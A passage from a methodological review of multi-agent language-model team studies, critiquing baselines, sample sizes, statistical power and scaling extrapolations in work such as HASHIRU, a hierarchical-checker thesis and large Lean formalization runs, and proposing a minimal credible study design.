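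HASHIRU answered five more MMLU mathematics questions correctly than the single model. A paired t-test gives *p* < 0.05 only if HASHIRU solved every question the single model solved and five more. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives *p* ≈ 0.27. On Humanity's Last Exam, the doubled score is two correct answers instead of one.

Two further tests had no baseline. HASHIRU predicted whether a conference had accepted each of 50 papers and was right on 29. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 16% of the time. The prompt also told the CEO to create three reviewers, so the test doesn't show that the CEO can decide when to create agents. The other test used 50 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Pai and colleagues worried that delegation might bypass the CEO's safeguards, but they tested the CEO without delegation. It handled all 50 safely, which is still compatible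 with a failure rate of up to 7%.

The prototype shows that the mechanism runs. The CEO created workers, refused to call an outside model once the budget ran out and added a tool to its own code. But Pai and colleagues planned to compare hiring and firing with a fixed team, and their results don't include this comparison. The results also can't show specialisation over time, since most questions took the system 15 seconds or less and the researchers didn't measure the effect of the CEO's notes.

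### A hierarchy of checkers

Mukkapati (2025) tested a deeper hierarchy in *The Over-Complication Anomaly*, an undergraduate thesis at Ohio State University. A top agent splits a question into at most three parts and creates an agent for each. Each new agent answers its part or splits it again, up to a limit of four levels. One checker looks for mistakes in each answer, and a second judges whether the combined result is coherent and complete. If either finds a fault, an agent must redo the work. Every agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

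The hierarchy scored 90.9% on GSM8K, 4.7 points above the plain model, and gained 7.28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that needs more reasoning. On MMLU itself it scored 68.81%, 12.19 points below the plain model. Mukkapati concludes that layers of checking help with multi-step reasoning but can hurt on questions that mostly test recall.

The test has a weak baseline because Mukkapati took the plain model's scores from published figures instead of running it on the same questions with the same scoring program. The hierarchy assembles one answer from the work of many agents, so it could lose marks because the program misread which option it chose. Sample size is not a problem, since the test covered 14,725 questions, and even if only 500 came from MMLU, the score on those would have a standard error of about two points.

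Mukkapati suggests that agents split questions they should have answered directly and that checkers found faults in correct answers. The number of requests supports the first explanation. The run made about 2.5 million requests, or 170 per question. A full tree with three branches per agent and four levels has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each makes about four requests (to decide whether to split, to answer, and to pass two checks), the total is 160, so the system probably often split questions as far as the limits allowed. However, the average covers all three benchmarks and doesn't show that splitting caused the drop on MMLU. Rerunning MMLU without the checkers, and then without the splitting, would test both explanations.

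The gains are also hard to interpret, because the hierarchy used about 170 requests where the plain model needs one. A majority vote over many separate answers might have gained as much. The thesis tested this design with only one old model and one set of prompts, so its uneven scores and heavy use of requests don't establish a general rule about hierarchies.

The thesis also casts doubt on HASHIRU's largest gain. It lists a published GSM8K score of 86.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while Pai and colleagues measured only 61% for their baseline, the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. A newer model is unlikely to be 25 points worse at school mathematics, so a problem with the prompt or the scoring may have lowered the baseline score. If the true baseline is at least 86%, HASHIRU's lead shrinks from 35 points to 10 or fewer.

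### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a new team solves 12 of 20 tasks. Its measured success rate is 60%, but the true rate could be very different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a team succeeds on 12 out of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so it might succeed less than half the time or outperform most competing systems.

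Comparing two systems takes many more tasks. Suppose a single agent truly succeeds 60% of the time and a team 75%. A study has 80% power if it would find a significant difference in 80% of repetitions. For that, each system needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150 tasks.

Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% takes nearly 1,500 tasks per system. Many of the gains researchers report for teams are five points or less.

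With only 20 tasks per system, a study would detect a real 15-point difference about 18% of the time. When it did, it would overstate the difference, because the observed difference has to reach about 30 points to be significant. Striking results from small studies therefore tend to shrink when someone repeats the study.

Giving both systems the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only tasks that one system solves and the other fails affect the comparison. If 20% of the tasks are solved only by the team and 5% only by the single agent, about 85 tasks are enough to detect the difference.

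### When the unit is a team's whole history

These calculations assume that task results are independent, which is wrong for agents that learn. One lucky success can decide which agent gets every later filings task, and one bad note can spoil the next thirty answers. Results from the same team are therefore related, so the team's whole history counts as one independent observation.

If five teams each do 40 tasks, a study has 200 results but only five independent observations of how a team develops. Suppose the teams' success rates change by +12, +3, −4, +9 and +5 points between the early and late tasks. The average gain is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +13, so the teams may not have improved at all. Even if all five had improved, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, would give *p* = 0.06. Giving each team more tasks would make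 the estimates for these five teams more precise, but the study would need more teams to better estimate how much development varies between teams.

Forty tasks are also very few for a specialist to learn from. In a team with four agents and four kinds of work, each agent may see about ten tasks of its own kind. This may be why ASPEC's specialists gained little from their memories. If a short stream of tasks produces no specialists, a longer one still might.

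### Problems that a larger sample doesn't fix

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct an unfair comparison. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same model (GPT-4.1), tools, answer format and method of counting usage throughout. Five of the six scored 2.56 to 11.29 points below the single agent and cost more for the accuracy they achieved. The difference between the sixth, EvoAgent, and the single agent was within the margin of error for one run.

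Task difficulty also limits what a prototype can show. On ARC, the single model in the HASHIRU study already scored 95%, so even a perfect team could have gained only five points. Humanity's Last Exam was too hard, and both systems failed nearly everything. When a study tests a team built on only one model, the results can reflect that model rather than the team. For example, EMMA's large lead with DeepSeek v3.2 almost vanished with Claude Opus 5.

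If a language-model judge favours long answers, a larger sample will only make the wrong result look more certain. To detect this bias, human graders would need to score some of the same answers without knowing which system wrote them.

Even a large, pre-registered prototype can have a faulty baseline. In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Jozefiak (2026) had five agents with different roles and information compete at forecasting against five identical ones. Over 4,130 forecasts, the diverse team had the better Brier score (0.0225 against 0.0275). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The diverse team won 9 of the 14 nights, but a team of equal skill would win at least 9 about 21% of the time. Jozefiak then found that an invented base rate in the experiment was wrong by a factor of 15,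 and that a constant forecast did as well as either team. Low Brier scores are easy to get on rare events, since forecasting 2% every time for something that happens 2% of the time scores about 0.02. The agents reasoned differently from one another but showed no forecasting skill.

### Two extrapolations that fail

Dochkina's study of coordination protocols also tested much larger teams. In 6,000 runs with GPT-4.1-mini, the quality score was 0.964 with 64 agents, 0.958 with 128 and 0.967 with 256, and the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.61). Dochkina concludes that the system scales to 256 agents without losing quality.

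The tasks, however, came from the easiest of the study's four levels. Each covered a single field and had three to five independent steps. The score was already 0.964, so extra agents had almost nothing to improve. In the 256-agent team, about 45% of agents chose to do nothing, which still left some 140 agents for at most five steps. On the hardest level, where stakeholders conflict and information is incomplete, teams of 32 and 64 agents running the same model scored 0.614. Only tasks like those could show whether 256 agents are better than 64.

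The cost figures are also hard to extrapolate. Dochkina describes scaling as sub-linear, and in an earlier series token use rose by only 12% between 8 and 64 agents. But the total at 64 agents was 3,537 tokens. If that covers the whole team, each agent used about 55 tokens, too few to do much work. From 64 to 256 agents, the cost rose 4.6-fold, more than the fourfold increase in agents.

The second case is the code output of Avalon's teams, which grew as *N*^0.41, where *N* is the number of specialists. The fit covers teams with one to eight specialists. Extending it to 1,000 predicts 17 times the output of a team with one. Zarov and colleagues advise against this because fits of this kind normally need data spanning several orders of magnitude, and because *N* leaves out the CEO.

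Suppose output were exactly proportional to team size, including the CEO. Going from one specialist to eight would grow the team from two to nine, so output would rise 4.5 times while *N*, the number of specialists, rose eightfold. A fit against *N* would then give an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1. At 1,000 specialists, that curve predicts 155 times the output of one, but the true figure would be about 500.

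The measured exponent of 0.41 is well below 0.73, so the missing CEO can't explain the whole slowdown. But plotting the same growth against total team size raises the exponent to about 0.57 and doubles the prediction for 1,000 specialists to 34 times, even though the two curves agree at the team sizes tested.

The kind of work matters as much. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. Extrapolated to 1,000 specialists, output would be about 95 times that of one specialist on open-ended tasks and 9 times on tasks with a fixed specification. Zarov and colleagues say that both the exponents and the difference between them need to be confirmed with a fit that counts the CEO.

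### The large runs of 2026

Much larger teams already exist. Zarov and colleagues cite around 10,000 concurrent agents in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This shows that the software can run that many agents at once, but not how many the proof needed.

Anthropic has run two very different teams on one problem, translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes both:

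| | First run (August 2026) | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Team | dozens of agents and a researcher | one lead and 999 helpers |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for mathematics | a shared database and code repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

In the first run, Prove2Me kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so an agent could look up which ones were ready to work on. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems this way, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform. In the second run, the prompt told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The helpers claimed tasks and shared notes in the database.

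If "dozens" means 50, a team 20 times as large finished about nine times sooner. But the second run also used a newer model, had no researcher steering it, and had 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of team size from these differences. It does show that lines of code can be a poor measure, since the shorter proof establishes the same theorem.

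The company Axiom Math used a smaller team with more human direction. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a written blueprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. There is no version of the project with a different team size for comparison.

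The best evidence on team size comes from a smaller controlled study, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents that shared a folder with agents that worked separately on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. A team of *k* communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4*k* separate ones, and the advantage grew with team size, up to 33 agents. But even the largest teams solved at most 8% of the tasks. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

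### Why proofs may not represent other work

A proof in Lean has an unusually clear measure of progress. Agents can work on separate statements in parallel, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed to the others. In the earlier model of surviving errors, this is equivalent to a lead that catches every error. If the lead instead caught three-quarters of the errors from 999 helpers that each make an error 10% of the time, the result would almost certainly contain a mistake. The lead would have to catch 99.9% of the errors to bring the chance of a faulty result below 10%.

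Lean also checks the plan indirectly. Axiom's agents followed published arguments, and translating these into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems. A team writing a merger report from a flawed plan would get no such warning. Even in mathematics, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to check that this is the statement they meant. Software with thorough tests comes closest to these conditions, while business advice and most research reports are much further from them.

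### What a prototype shows well

One working example is enough to show that a mechanism can run, as with HASHIRU's budget. Prototypes also tend to reveal common failures. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once, and the logs may show its cause. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs would probably not appear in those 20.

Some failures appear only at scale. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A ten-agent prototype could have run on the same machine without reaching those limits.

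A prototype can also give a rough measure of resource use without a baseline. Mukkapati's 170 requests per question would deter many developers however accurate the answers were, but the figure applies only to that size of team and kind of task.

### A minimal credible study

A small study of whether specialisation over time helps could follow these steps:

1. Choose several kinds of task that a program can score, and on which a single agent succeeds 40–70% of the time.
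2. Compare three arrangements with the same model, tools and token limit: a team whose agents keep their own notes and usually get the same kind of work, a team that shares its notes and gets tasks at random, and a single agent.
3. Run each arrangement through 12 separate histories of 200 practice tasks, in a different random order each time.
4. Freeze the notes and give every team the same 50 new tasks. Compare the arrangements using one score per history.
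5. Repeat the test with the notes wiped and then with the agents' tasks swapped, to find out where any advantage comes from.
6. Write down the main comparison, and how to count unfinished runs, before collecting any data. Repeat the main comparison on a second model.

Twelve histories per arrangement are enough to detect a ten-point difference with 80% power if teams' true success rates vary by about five points around an average of 70%. Five per arrangement would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. A pilot should measure the variation between teams first, because greater variation would require more histories.

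Steps 3 and 4 take 9,000 task runs across the three arrangements, which would cost about $155 at the thesis's 1.7 cents per question. Tasks long enough to need a team might cost a dollar or more each, bringing the total to at least $9,000 before the memory wipes, the swaps and the second model. A developer who can afford only a few histories can still report costs, failures and the interval around any difference in success.
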